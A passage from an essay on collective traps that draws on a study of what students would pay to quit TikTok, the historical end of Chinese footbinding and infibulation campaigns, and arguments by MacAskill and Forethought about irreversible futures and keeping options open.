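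An experiment in living therefore has to be large enough to show what caused the result. In 1825 the Welsh reformer Robert Owen tried to build a new kind of society at New Harmony, Indiana, with several hundred people, but it broke up within about two years. Owen let in almost anyone who came and kept changing the rules, so the failure doesn't prove that common property is bad for people. Repeating such an experiment in a thousand communities would be much harder than having a thousand people each toss a coin about their jobs.

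Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay for a shared change. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their own TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of other students at the same university as well. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their answers.

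In the 2023 version of the paper, users on average wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. This is the same pattern as at the law firm, where people lose 2 points by leaving alone and gain 3 by leaving together. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that many active users would prefer the platform not to exist, whereas an economist who looked only at the $59 would conclude that the students benefited from TikTok.

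The study measured what students would pay, which depends on their guesses about a month without TikTok, something most of them had never experienced. They may have underestimated how much they would miss, or how soon another app would take TikTok's place. Like Levitt's study, the housing lottery and the Facebook experiment, this one did not measure flourishing as a whole, and we can't learn from any of the four whether people's characters improved or whether they did more worthwhile work.

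### How families gave up footbinding

For centuries, most Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. When a girl was about six to eight years old, her mother or another woman bent the four smaller toes under each foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The binding caused severe pain for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that families were caught in a bad convention that each had a reason to follow as long as the others did.

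Foot-binding probably began as a fashion among palace dancers around the tenth century. Richer families copied the palace and poorer families copied them, until smaller feet meant higher status. By the nineteenth century it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the area. Some parents thought it useless but bound their daughters' feet anyway, because they expected no respectable family to let a son marry a girl with natural feet. A mother who applied Williams's test might have doubted the ideal, but if she had acted on her doubts when other families didn't, her daughter could have been left unable to marry.

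Mackie compares this to a theatre where the tallest people sit at the front and then stand up, so everyone behind them has to stand too. Nobody sees any better than before, but anyone who sits down sees nothing.

The Manchu emperors tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed, despite threatening harsh penalties. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that the members' daughters would have someone to marry. Chinese reformers formed their own national society in 1897, which eventually had 300,000 members. The societies also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that the rest of the world didn't do it.

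In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for successive generations of girls, since a woman whose feet were bound in 1889 would still have had bound feet in 1919. Even so, a custom that had lasted for centuries disappeared there in about twenty years.

The law firm example helps explain how this could happen. Suppose 40 per cent of the lawyers promise one another to work short hours. The rest won't join them, because the tipping point is 50 per cent. But if the 40 per cent then convince everyone that long hours are worse than people had thought, so that they seem worth 4 + *p* instead of 5 + *p*, the tipping point falls to 25 per cent. Forty per cent is now more than enough, and the others follow. Mackie thinks the pledges and the education campaign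 worked together in this way.

Other researchers doubt this account. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, connect footbinding to the work that women and girls did at home, such as spinning and weaving. Girls with bound feet could still do this work, which became less valuable when factories began to sell cheap cloth. Gates also found that the village women she surveyed had almost never heard any campaigning against footbinding. This is a serious problem for the claim that the societies ended footbinding in the countryside, although Mackie replies that they may have influenced villages indirectly.

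*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) questions the role of marriage in footbinding. In a sample of 7,314 rural women, two-thirds did not marry into a better-off family, and 22 per cent married into a worse-off one. This counts against the idea that binding usually helped girls to rise in society. It is weaker evidence against the theory that families were trapped in the practice, because once everyone binds, girls marry no better than they would if nobody did. To test that theory, we would need to know what happened to girls with natural feet in villages where nearly all other girls had bound feet.

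The two explanations are compatible. Cheap factory cloth would have made binding less worthwhile, which lowers the tipping point just as an education campaign does. Governments can also get families to change together, if families expect one another to obey. The Japanese colonial authorities in Taiwan stamped out footbinding and recorded it in the censuses of 1905 and 1915, according to a Taipei Times (2019) review of the book *Footbinding as Fashion*.

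Mackie wanted to help end infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting practised in parts of north-east Africa. In one survey of Somali students, 60 per cent of the women thought genital cutting should be abolished, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. Researchers can detect this kind of trap by asking people both what they would do and what they would like everyone to do.

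But asking people may give a misleading answer if they have never known anything else. When an interviewer asked Sudanese women whether they had trouble urinating after infibulation, they said it was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes, which they also called normal. Women who believe this is normal have no reason to want a shared change. Mackie thinks people need to learn that there is an alternative before they can organise to adopt it, as the Chinese did when they heard that women elsewhere did not bind their feet.

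### Changes that nobody can undo

Chinese families could stop binding their daughters' feet because there were still girls whose feet were unbound, and other countries to learn from. A change that removed every alternative would be harder to correct. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that such changes may come fairly soon, and that we should try to make the future good as well as ensure that humanity survives.

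Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think a future that looks excellent might still fall far short of the best one we could reach. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and at peace, with very little animal suffering. These people might be blissful but have no real friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if an objective list theory is true. Or they might devote their resources to knowledge and art when only pleasure matters.

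They illustrate this with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48. Because the factors are multiplied, one low score greatly reduces a future's value. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth about 0.07, although its average score is 0.74.

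The model assumes that goods multiply but doesn't establish it. If we took the average of the five factors instead, a typical future would be worth 0.5. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one thing right may get the others right as well. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as it is when they are independent.

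Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only moral views on which every pair of prospects can be ranked. If some futures are too different to rank, as in a partial ordering, we can't always say what fraction of the best future's value another future would have.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these fractions using gambles. If the common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best achievable future, then we should give it up for a gamble with equal chances of that best future and human extinction. Most people would surely refuse. They may be timid, or unable to imagine how good the best future would be. But their refusal may also show that a hundred billion happy lives are worth more than the argument implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

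A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers build aircraft all the time. Engineers can see whether an aircraft flies, but people may not notice that their society has missed something important. The paper suggests that future people might alter their own preferences, and their children's, until they were highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

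Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such a mistake could become permanent. A government with very advanced AI might set up a system to enforce its constitution indefinitely, or create a population designed to approve of it. It would not need to spy on these citizens, because they would never want to rebel. They would say in surveys that they were satisfied, and nobody alive would have lived differently. These technologies may never arrive, but if they did, they could remove most of the evidence people now use to discover mistakes about how to live.

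### Keeping alternatives open

One response is to put off irreversible decisions until we know more. Suppose a society could settle permanently on a way of life worth 6 points, or wait a generation with a 30 per cent chance of discovering one worth 10. Waiting brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points, so it is worthwhile if the losses from delay are smaller than that. This assumes that people will recognise the better life when they find it, which they may not if their tests are poor.

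Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms made it easier to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

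A drawback of temporary rules is that good ones expire too. If the ban on slavery lapsed every 19 years, people at risk of being enslaved again could hardly plan their lives. Some good things in life also depend on closing off alternatives. A couple who renegotiated their marriage every year would keep their options open, but might never trust each other enough to buy a house or have children.

Delay also harms people who need help now. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that very long delays to advanced AI are rarely best, because people go on suffering and dying in the meantime. He favours a brief pause once such systems exist, so that developers can study them before using them fully.

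Someone also has to enforce the delay, because if one country waits, another may go ahead. Forethought warns that putting a single project in charge could create a power that nobody can remove. Preventing every irreversible change for centuries would probably take a world authority with great control over people's lives, and creating that authority might itself be irreversible.

Most defenders of delay therefore make more modest proposals. *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, but argues for a shorter period of reflection before humanity spreads through space. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests starting with small pauses, in the hope that a society that has learned to reflect a little will choose to reflect for longer.

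Sometimes no choice keeps every option open. Foot-binding had to begin in childhood, so a Chinese mother in 1880 could not leave the decision to her daughter as an adult. Waiting would have ruled out binding, and perhaps limited whom her daughter could marry.
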